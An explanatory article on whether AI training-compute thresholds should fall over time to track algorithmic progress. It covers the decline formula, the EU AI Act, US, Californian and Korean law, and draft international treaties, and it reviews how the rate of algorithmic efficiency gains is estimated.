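# Lowering AI compute thresholds in step with measured algorithmic progress

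## What is a declining compute threshold, and why would anyone want one?

A compute threshold is an amount of training arithmetic above which an AI model's developer can face extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The strictest proposals ban training above the threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations. A 2023 United States executive order set one at 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A declining compute threshold is one that is lowered over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less arithmetic, so a fixed threshold gradually comes to correspond to a higher level of capability than its authors intended.

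### What the line counts

Training a model means repeatedly showing it data and adjusting its internal numbers, and each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions. The total number of these operations is the model's training compute. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

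Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the scale with Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 A100s a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of that size would cost around $70 million. That figure assumes a newer chip at a rental price they admit is rather optimistic, and it excludes staff and all computing other than the final large run.

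Regulators care about what a model can do and what harm could follow, and compute is only indirectly related to either. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting data), a relationship known as a scaling law. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks, and a model that performs better can do more damage if misused. Heim and Koessler find that none of these links is tight, and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still favour it for practical reasons. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, from the design of the model and the amount of data, and has a strong financial reason to do so. Capability tests can't be run until the model exists, and a developer who wants to avoid regulation can choose tests on which the model does badly. A cloud company can also confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the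 model's design or its training data. Heim and Koessler therefore propose compute as a first filter. A model that crosses the threshold gets a closer look, and evaluations of the model then determine most of what its developer must do.

Some critics doubt that compute is good enough even for that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who considers the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds shortsighted. A declining threshold responds to the complaint about hard-coding, but it does less to address the uncertain relationship between compute and risk. For example, developers can make a finished model more capable by running it for longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute.

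### The rule

"Algorithmic progress" can mean either a fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability or a rise in the capability that a given amount of compute yields, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the two. The first sense is the useful one here because a threshold is measured in compute. Progress of 3x a year means that a developer can reach the same performance a year later with a third of the compute.

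As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same abilities with less compute and so stay below a fixed threshold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to train a network to the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Suppose a regulator in 2012 had wanted to monitor models as capable as AlexNet and had set a threshold at AlexNet's training compute. By 2019, a developer could have matched AlexNet with about 2% of that compute, well below the threshold. To keep covering such models, the regulator would have had to divide the threshold by 44.

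The general rule does this division year by year:

T(t) = T0 / g^t

T0 is the threshold at the start, t is the number of years since then, and g is the yearly progress factor. If an estimate is given as a halving time of h months, g = 2^(12/h).

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, g is 2, and a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP falls to 5 × 10^25 after one year. If it halves every eight months, g is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and the threshold falls to about 3.5 × 10^25. The two results are close after one year but not after three. By then, yearly halving has lowered the threshold to 1.25 × 10^25, a level the eight-month rate reached a year earlier, and the eight-month rate has lowered it to about 4.4 × 10^24.

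The formula lowers the threshold smoothly, but a law would more likely lower it in steps. With one cut a year, the threshold on the day before each cut would be g times the formula's value. To keep the threshold from ever exceeding that value, a legislator would have to make each cut in advance.

The only hard part of the rule is measuring g, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year. After twelve months, a 10^26 threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10^25 under the lowest estimate and 1.7 × 10^24 under the highest.

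Effective compute is the training compute a developer would have needed to match a model's performance using the algorithms of some reference date. If a model took C operations to train and algorithms have improved by a factor of g^t since that date, its effective compute is C × g^t. "C is above T0 / g^t" is equivalent to "C × g^t is above T0", so the purpose of lowering the threshold in ordinary compute is to keep it constant in effective compute.

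In 2024, Heim and Koessler considered regulating effective compute directly but advised against it for the time being. Researchers had not agreed on which measure of performance to use, nobody could know the figure before training, and checking it might require access to a developer's trade secrets. A declining threshold avoids some of these problems because developers still count plain FLOP, which they can do in advance, and the threshold falls to account for better algorithms. But somebody still has to estimate g, and the same value applies to every developer. A developer with unusually good private methods gets more out of each operation than the formula assumes, so it can stay under the threshold with a model that the rule was supposed to cover.

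### Cheaper chips are a separate matter

Training also gets cheaper because hardware improves, but only algorithmic efficiency belongs in g. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes hardware price-performance, measured in FLOP per dollar, from algorithmic efficiency, which is performance per FLOP. If chips halve in price, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs half as much but produces the same model. Heim and Koessler make this point in objecting to the wording of the EU Act, which lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for amending its threshold.

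An index that counted cheaper hardware as algorithmic progress would lower the threshold too far. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of price-performance every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips, or about 1.4x a year. If algorithmic progress also halves the compute needed every eight months, the dollar cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by about 3.9x a year, of which 2.8x comes from algorithms. A regulator who used that falling cost as the index would set the threshold 2.7 times too low after three years. Over the seven years covered by the AlexNet figures, algorithmic progress cut the compute needed by a factor of 44, and Moore's law, the long-run trend of improving chips, contributed another factor of 11. AlexNet-level training therefore became nearly 500 times cheaper, but the matching cut in a threshold would still have been a factor of 44.

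Hardware prices do matter to a regulator in another way, because they determine who can afford to cross the threshold. As compute gets cheaper, smaller companies and university groups come into scope, and the regulator has more developers to supervise. Heim and Koessler treat this as a possible argument for *raising* a threshold, but acknowledge that doing so means accepting more risk in exchange for less paperwork.

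### Which purposes call for a falling line

Whether a threshold should fall depends on the purpose of the policy. Pistillo and colleagues say the same about the level at which it is set. A regulator may want to scrutinize the few largest models of the day, keep regulating every model above a fixed level of capability, or prohibit training beyond a ceiling.

A falling threshold is a mistake if the aim is to pick out the largest models. Regulators have reason to watch these models because they may have abilities nobody has seen before, and which models count as the largest depends on what else exists. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that the compute of notable training runs had been growing about 4x a year, so a threshold meant to stay near the top has to rise. They describe rules that would raise it automatically, such as setting it at the compute of the highest-compute model to date, or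 one order of magnitude below that. If a regulator with this aim instead lowered the threshold by a factor of 2.8 a year while the largest runs grew by 4x, the ratio between the two would grow about elevenfold each year, and the rule would soon cover many ordinary models. Even a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Pistillo and colleagues count two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by 2024.

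The formula is meant to keep a fixed capability in scope. The worry that a model can help somebody build a biological weapon does not go away when larger models appear, and it gets worse when more developers can afford to train such a model. Heim and Koessler agree that lowering the threshold at the pace of algorithmic progress would keep it at a given level of capability, but they treat that pace as an upper limit. Regulators ultimately care about risk, and the risk from a given capability can shrink. Evaluations may show that models of that size are harmless, defenders may gain more from them than attackers do, or institutions may get better at coping. Each cut to the threshold also brings in developers with less money and fewer lawyers. A regulator could therefore accept the formula and still want a g below the measured one.

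The idea of a declining compute threshold reached a wide public through a proposal to ban large training runs. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an essay in TIME in response to an open letter that had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He thought six months was far too short because making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and a ceiling on the compute anyone may use in training. He wanted states to lower that ceiling over time "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He also wanted them to track every GPU sold (the type of chip on which developers train AI) and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He did not specify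 where the ceiling should start or how fast it should fall.

Later proposals named specific thresholds. Miotti and Wasil called for a global cap on training compute in *Taking control* (2023). Pistillo and colleagues report that the paper suggested starting at 10^24 FLOP, well below the estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them specify thresholds for prohibiting training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and three of those four also set a lower threshold above which training needs a licence or monitoring.

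A ban has to take effect before the dangerous model exists, so it can hardly be based on anything but compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) states a preference for limiting training by the capabilities of the resulting system. Lowering the threshold too late also does more harm under a ban than under a reporting rule. When a reporting threshold is too high for a year, the regulator can usually go back and examine the models it missed. But if a ban's threshold is too high for that long, somebody may train the model the ban was meant to prevent, and Barnett argues that other states could then find it infeasible to verify that every copy was gone. He concludes that governments must lower the threshold once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it.

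Governments could also try to reduce g itself. The regime Barnett describes restricts research that would make the threshold less effective, including research that raises general AI capabilities, and he thinks some such restriction is likely necessary for restraint to last more than a few months. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past algorithmic innovations, examined how many of them developers could still have found under compute caps of various sizes, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

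The remaining option is to start with a low threshold. The 2025 agreement justifies its limits partly by the buffer they leave against algorithmic progress. It sets its monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP, about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By the same formula, if a threshold starts at a tenth of the compute that a dangerous model would need, and that requirement halves every eight months, the buffer is gone in a little over two years.

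## What do existing laws and proposals say about lowering the threshold?

Once better algorithms have used up a buffer like that, someone needs the legal authority to lower the threshold. Legislators and treaty drafters have mostly left that decision to an agency, a council or a later vote. None of the seven texts in the table lowers its threshold automatically, and the European governments that have pressed for a change want the threshold raised.

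| Text | Threshold in FLOP | Who can change it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | "When necessary" |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Secretary of Commerce | Regularly, as needed |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | State legislature, with advice from a state department | Yearly advice from 2027 |
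| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, if the run also costs over $100 million | A state agency | Yearly from 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Government, by decree | Whenever it amends the decree |
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 10^24 for a ban, 10^21 for regulation | Member states, later an international agency | Review at least once a year |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 for a ban, 10^22 for monitoring | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | At any time |

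### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model's developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The third paragraph of *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when technological changes, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make an amendment necessary for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is secondary legislation with which the Commission can change specified parts of a law without sending the whole law back through Parliament. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the paragraph as a statutory duty to update the threshold,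 but the paragraph sets no deadline or review interval, and the Commission decides when an update is necessary. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, also calls for adjustment over time without specifying a rate.

The wording is unclear about whether the threshold should go up or down. The mention of better algorithms suggests lowering it, to keep a fixed capability in scope. But "the state of the art" and the definition of high impact capabilities suggest raising it, to follow the most advanced models of the day.

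The two readings soon lead to very different thresholds. Suppose the Commission had started adjusting the threshold when the Act entered into force in August 2024. With algorithmic progress of 3x a year, a threshold tied to the original capability would have fallen to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP by August 2026. If the largest training runs grew by 4x a year, a threshold tied to their size would have risen to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 144 times as high. The Commission could defend either threshold under Article 51(3).

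Article 97 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission the power to change the threshold by delegated act for five years from 1 August 2024. The power then renews automatically for periods of the same length unless Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) opposes it. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before the first period ends, so by around the start of November 2028. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to each delegated act, which either can extend by another three. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. The Commission would have to allow for that delay when choosing a lower threshold, or the threshold would be out of date when it took effect.

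The Commission can also regulate a model below the threshold without changing the threshold. Article 51(1)(b) lets it designate an individual model as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

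These two procedures make a badly placed threshold less serious than it would be under a ban. If the threshold is too high, the Commission still has the legal power to act on a model below it, but it has to find the model first. The duty to notify in advance applies to developers who meet the compute threshold, so the Commission may learn about a very efficient model only after its release. Handling models case by case also gets harder as algorithms improve, because more capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

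### The pressure in Europe has been upward

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had lobbied to raise the European threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. It preferred to handle the matter separately from its broader effort to simplify EU digital rules, since it could change the threshold alone by delegated act.

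The Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act changing the threshold by early October 2026. An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments neither suspend nor defer the obligations on general-purpose models.

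The unchanged threshold of 10^25 FLOP is now out of date on both readings of Article 51(3). Many ordinary models exceed it, so it no longer distinguishes the leading ones. It is also too high to cover every model as capable as those trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2024. With algorithmic progress of 3x a year, a developer using just under 10^25 FLOP in August 2026 could match a model that would have taken about 9 × 10^25 FLOP two years earlier.

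### The advice to move to 10^26

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP. The study was published in early October 2025 (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), commissioned it from outside experts, and their recommendations do not commit the Commission.

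Erben and colleagues want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think 10^25 FLOP would cover too many, including models from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator would not have enough staff to assess them all. They estimated how many models would exceed that level at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and the extremes of their uncertainty range were 25 and 2,007. A small team could handle 25 models, but 2,007 would overwhelm almost any agency, so it is hard to plan for the workload.

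One proposal would have the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year with help from technical experts. Each review would consider the number of models above the threshold, the capability gains in recent models and the evidence of algorithmic efficiency improvements. The proposal includes no weights for combining these factors. In practice, the number of models could easily outweigh the evidence on algorithmic efficiency, because officials can count models with far less difficulty than they can measure algorithmic progress.

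Erben and colleagues would also set each new threshold high enough to allow for growth in training compute between reviews. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it roughly doubles in six months, so they would leave room for that doubling. They also suggest that regulators publish non-binding projections of future thresholds based on the same growth rate. This is the only yearly rate of change that any of these texts attaches to a threshold, and it would raise the threshold. At that rate, the move from 10^25 to 10^26 would cover only about 17 to 20 months of growth. If the growth continued and the regulator kept the same aim, a threshold of 10^26 set in late 2025 would be due for another tenfold increase by mid-2027.

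The projections are meant to help developers plan. A training run typically takes two to six months, and Erben and colleagues want regulators to avoid surprising a developer partway through one unless there is an emergency. This matters even more when the threshold is falling, because a developer who starts a run just below it can end up above it before the run finishes. A legislator could prevent this by applying the threshold in force on the day a run starts. But then a developer could start early to get the older threshold, and a long run would finish under a threshold that better algorithms had already made outdated.

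The study compares three ways of making adjustments:

- **A link to the largest runs.** The regulator could set the line one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. This works automatically, but leading companies could influence the result by choosing what to disclose, and the method may miss gains in algorithmic efficiency.
- **Reviews at set dates.** These give time for consultation. Developers can plan their runs around the dates, however, and a fixed interval may be too long when the technology changes quickly.
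- **Ongoing assessment by an expert body.** This can respond fastest, but it takes permanent technical staff and leaves companies less certain about what the next threshold will be.

Erben and colleagues tentatively favour ongoing assessment by a dedicated body, which they combine with the twice-yearly reviews in their summary. They would also consider emergency procedures and a minimum period between changes. They accept that algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, but would lower it only as a last resort.

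Their advice follows from their aim. Someone who wants to keep a particular dangerous capability in scope has no reason to accept 10^26, because the number of models above the threshold doesn't measure how dangerous the models below it are. Erben and colleagues list the choice between these two aims among the open questions for policymakers. They choose one for their recommendations, and most of the disagreement over the European figure is about whether to accept that choice.

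### American and Korean law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce more freedom than the Commission has. Section 4.2(b) directed the Secretary to define which models developers had to report, and to update the definition regularly as needed. The threshold of 10^26 operations was a default until the Secretary acted. The order allowed changes in either direction, so the Secretary could have lowered the threshold without waiting for Congress. President Trump revoked the order before the Commerce Department issued a final rule.

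The order also had a second default threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. If biological models can be hazardous with a thousandth of the compute, a separate threshold covers them without lowering the general one and so covering thousands of chatbots. The separate threshold still needs updating, because developers of biological models also find better algorithms.

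California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must assess each year whether this definition still fits technological developments and recommend any changes. Only the legislature can change the threshold, by passing a new statute, so the department could recommend lowering it several years in a row without any change being made.

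SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. Its final text kept the threshold at 10^26 operations until January 2027, then required the state's Government Operations Agency to set it by regulation and update it yearly. (An earlier version also covered models expected to match the performance of a 10^26 run.) In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) write that updating was "notably absent" from the final draft apart from an adjustment for inflation. This fairly describes the bill's dollar figures, but not its compute threshold.

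The dollar figures would have limited what the agency could do. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, and the agency could not lower that amount. Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $70 million. At that price, the cost condition would already have been stricter than the compute threshold, so cutting the threshold to 10^25 would have brought in no additional models. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would have made a dangerous capability cheaper to reach, while the dollar limit rose with inflation. Any legislature that wants its compute threshold to fall would therefore also have to lower or drop any such cost condition.

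South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP alongside other criteria. The government can amend the decree without going back to the National Assembly, so the threshold is easier to change than under California's SB 53. Like the other laws, the Act leaves the timing and direction of any change to officials.

### The draft treaties

Drafters of the treaties proposed so far have thought more about revision, because a treaty is harder to amend than a statute and these treaties would ban training above their thresholds. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would start with a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, above which states would prohibit AI systems, and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, above which developers would have to show that they had followed safety rules. Member states would meet to review the Moratorium Threshold a year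 after the treaty entered into force, and at least once a year after that.

The treaty explains the reason for these reviews in its article on revisions, which recognizes that dangerous AI will take fewer computing resources over time because of algorithmic progress and other improvements, such as new prompting techniques. That comes closer to endorsing a declining threshold than anything in the laws above. But the treaty doesn't quantify the expected decline, and the article has no voting rule or provision for disagreement between states, so a deadlocked conference would leave the ban at 10^24 for another year. Under the treaty, states would also negotiate to set up an international agency that would take over adjusting both thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium altogether if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

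*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a more developed procedure. It would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance. It would also limit further training of models that predate the agreement to 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many had published the trained parameters. The drafters accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, but think states could prevent large modifications to them.

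That third limit addresses a problem that a declining threshold can't solve, because a cut applies to future training and does nothing about a capable model that anyone can already download. If such a model needs only a little extra training to become dangerous, the relevant figure is the compute for the extra training alone. MIRI's draft sets this limit ten times lower than the one for new models, but describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

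The agreement divides the power to change thresholds between two bodies. An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, sets overall policy and acts only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body, which has a Director-General, runs the system day to day. The technical body may modify the thresholds, but any Council member can veto its decisions. If a change is urgent and "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can put it into effect immediately, but it expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

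If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 9% in thirty days, so the emergency power would make little difference against steady improvement. It would matter if somebody published a new method that cut the requirement by a factor of five or ten. Even then, the old threshold would return unless the two governments agreed on the lower one within the thirty days. The article doesn't specify whether the Director-General may impose the same emergency change again.

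Routine cuts are subject to the veto from the start, so either government could block one even if the technical staff thought it was overdue. The veto also stops either government from raising the threshold alone, a danger the drafters probably had in mind as well. But even without a vote, a fixed threshold becomes more permissive as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, then after two years of deadlock a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what took 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the deadlock began.

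MIRI's example international agreement would restrict research into better algorithms, so that the threshold needs fewer cuts, and would start with a low threshold of 10^24 FLOP. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that a run of this size would cost around a million dollars and use less compute than two near-frontier models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). MIRI assumes that the agreement would take one to two years to come into effect, during which algorithms would keep improving. At the 3x a year MIRI cites, the largest permitted run on the first day would be equivalent to a run of between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 algorithms. At the upper end, a legal run could produce a better model than either of those two.

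MIRI calls its choice of 10^24 a gamble that nobody could build a superintelligence with that much compute and the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. No measurement supports the number. MIRI argues that setting the threshold too high would do so much harm that negotiators should start well below the level they fear is dangerous. That argument supports a low starting point but can't show that 10^24 is low enough, and MIRI leaves negotiators free to revise the figure.

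The agreement would give its technical body some evidence for revising the thresholds. Developers would have to submit their code, data and planned compute before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and the technical body could ask for copies of the model during training. If models in this range became more capable each year, the staff would see that progress was continuing despite the research restrictions. No agency under the EU or American laws gets this kind of information about models below the threshold.

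The two treaties' figures of 10^24 also measure slightly different quantities. Miotti and Wasil count operations on 32-bit numbers. MIRI's drafters count either the total operations in the developer's format or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. These counting rules affect how much training a threshold allows, and MIRI's technical body could propose changes to them. A state that wanted to relax the ban could therefore try to change the definition of an operation without changing the 10^24 figure.

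### Discretion in place of a formula

Under each of these texts, the threshold stays the same unless someone acts. Arnold and Bernardo, who work on AI law, think legislators underestimate this problem. They call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", because a law that isn't updated may soon stop covering the systems its drafters had in mind. They do not assume that the threshold should fall. The law may cover too much because large models turn out to pose few risks, too little because more efficient training has made smaller models dangerous, or both.

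Arnold and Bernardo identify three reasons why legislators leave updating mechanisms out of laws. Companies find it hard to plan around unpredictable changes, legislators worry that an agency will stretch the law far beyond its original scope, and agencies may lack the necessary knowledge or staff. Arnold and Bernardo would address these problems with reviews at predictable dates, a list of the evidence an agency must consider, a competent body with enough resources, and public notice before each change. They would also let the agency act between reviews when necessary.

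Their main protection against overreach is a purpose clause limiting future updates. One of their examples would allow updates to extend "only to those models that represent the most advanced models to date" in some domain, or to models that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. On its own, the first criterion would rule out most threshold cuts meant to hold capability fixed, because the models these cuts bring into scope are no longer the most advanced by then. The second would permit such cuts if the agency could show that the models were still dangerous. The wording of a purpose clause could therefore determine whether the agency can lower a threshold at all.

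A declining threshold would also raise concerns about overreach, which Arnold and Bernardo illustrate with an update that multiplies the number of regulated models by several orders of magnitude. A threshold that falls threefold a year drops by a factor of 81 in four years, while more developers become able to afford runs of any given size. The number of models above the threshold could grow greatly even if the agency followed its instructions exactly. Legislators who want this result would have to say so in advance and exempt models that have proved harmless or fallen out of use. Arnold and Bernardo suggest both exemptions.

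Discretion has advantages over a formula. An agency can pause the cuts if evaluations show that the newly covered models are safe, or make a larger cut after a sudden breakthrough. It can also weigh its own capacity, as Erben and colleagues advise. But an agency that is short of staff or under pressure from local companies can postpone the decision, and the threshold meanwhile becomes more permissive as algorithms improve. Under a formula, the threshold would fall unless the agency publicly decided to stop it, and companies that wanted a higher threshold would have to argue for one.

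Legislators already use automatic formulas where they trust the underlying index. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts each year in line with California's consumer price index. The bill could rely on that index because government statisticians publish it using a settled method. Algorithmic progress has no such official index, and published estimates of its rate differ widely.

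## How fast is algorithmic progress, and how is it estimated?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3x to 60x a year, and the uncertainty around some of them is as wide as that range. Nearly all of them come from lists of existing models that record each model's training compute, performance and release date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, a co-author of two of the estimates below, explains that these lists are short because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, tend to become too easy within a year or two. Epoch AI is a research organization that keeps public data on AI models.

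To get a yearly rate from such a list, researchers either fit an equation in which performance depends on both compute and date, or pick a level of performance and track the smallest amount of compute that has reached it. For recent models, the second method usually gives a higher rate.

### Fitting a trend to language-model results

The AlexNet study tracked a single level of performance, and Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends heavily on which level is chosen. If the target is easy, early models can reach it with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little. If the target is hard, algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) avoided choosing a target by fitting one equation to all their models. Two of them had already tried this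 on image recognition and found a halving time of nine months.

They gathered results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231, dating from 2012 to 2023. Performance in this study means loss on standard collections of text, such as one made up of Wikipedia articles. The equation starts from a known scaling law:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. A larger model or more text lowers the loss, with diminishing returns.

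Ho and colleagues then accounted for time by assuming that better methods make each parameter and each piece of text more effective every year, at constant rates. A later model therefore counts as if it had more parameters and text than it does. They estimated the rates that best explain why newer models have lower loss than older ones of the same size. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add. If the effectiveness of a parameter doubled every 24 months and that of a piece of text every 12, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months.

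Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, or about 2.7x a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (6.3x to 1.8x a year). People usually quote this as 3x. But it was one of about 90 versions they tried, and when they pooled the ten that best predicted held-out data, the interval widened to 1.5–17.6 months. The later conference paper by Ho and colleagues keeps the halving time of about 8 months but gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months (64x to 1.5x a year).

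The upper end of the published interval therefore rose about tenfold between the two versions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still puts efficiency gains at roughly 2–6x a year, a range that it takes from a 2024 study and that matches the earlier version's interval. A legislator who relied on that summary would think the rate was known much more precisely than it is.

Most of the models in the study are also of little interest to a regulator today, because more than half use designs that developers have since largely abandoned in favour of the transformer, the architecture introduced in 2017 on which most current language models run. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis on these older designs alone, they got a similar halving time of 8.8 months, but the interval ran from -30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that models were getting less efficient,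 so with roughly half the data gone, the method could no longer show that efficiency had improved.

The study also leaves out everything after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now do a great deal of further training, for example to make models reason through a problem before answering. The study doesn't capture the resulting gains because it measures only text prediction up to 2023.

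Nobody has seen savings as large as the equation implies. The trend amounts to about 22,000x from 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000x in their data. They think this may be because nobody trained very large language models in 2014, so there is no large early model for a later one to match. Still, they warn against assuming that a developer could now match a large model with a tiny one by applying every modern improvement.

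Whitfill (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The equation treats every developer in a given year as having equally good algorithms. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the fitted equation attributes some of the effect of their methods to compute and understates algorithmic progress. If the developers with the best methods use less compute, it overstates progress. Ho concedes that this is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper, since the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of what he and his colleagues reported. At that rate, compute requirements would halve about every six years, and a threshold set in 2024 would hardly need lowering yet.

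Developers seem to differ a great deal in how much compute they need to reach a given capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that techniques specific to particular developers change that amount by up to 61x. Improvements shared across the industry reduced it by only 7.5x over the whole period studied, while the compute used for leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold. If those figures are right, the gap between two developers at one date can be larger than all the progress the industry shared over the period.

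### Converting benchmark scores into compute

Loss on a passage of text is only an indirect guide to whether a model can write software or solve a physics problem. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used benchmark scores instead. No benchmark can separate both very weak and very strong models, so they put models and benchmarks on a common scale, much as chess sites give ratings to both players and puzzles:

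score = S(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how quickly scores rise with capability. S is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high setting has a capability of 2.65.

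The second step relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted to all models would mix the two effects. The researchers therefore estimated k within families of models that one developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the compute adds about 0.12 to capability.

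They used k to calculate b for every model and found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Each year's rise had the same effect as doubling compute about two and a half times, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, a year.

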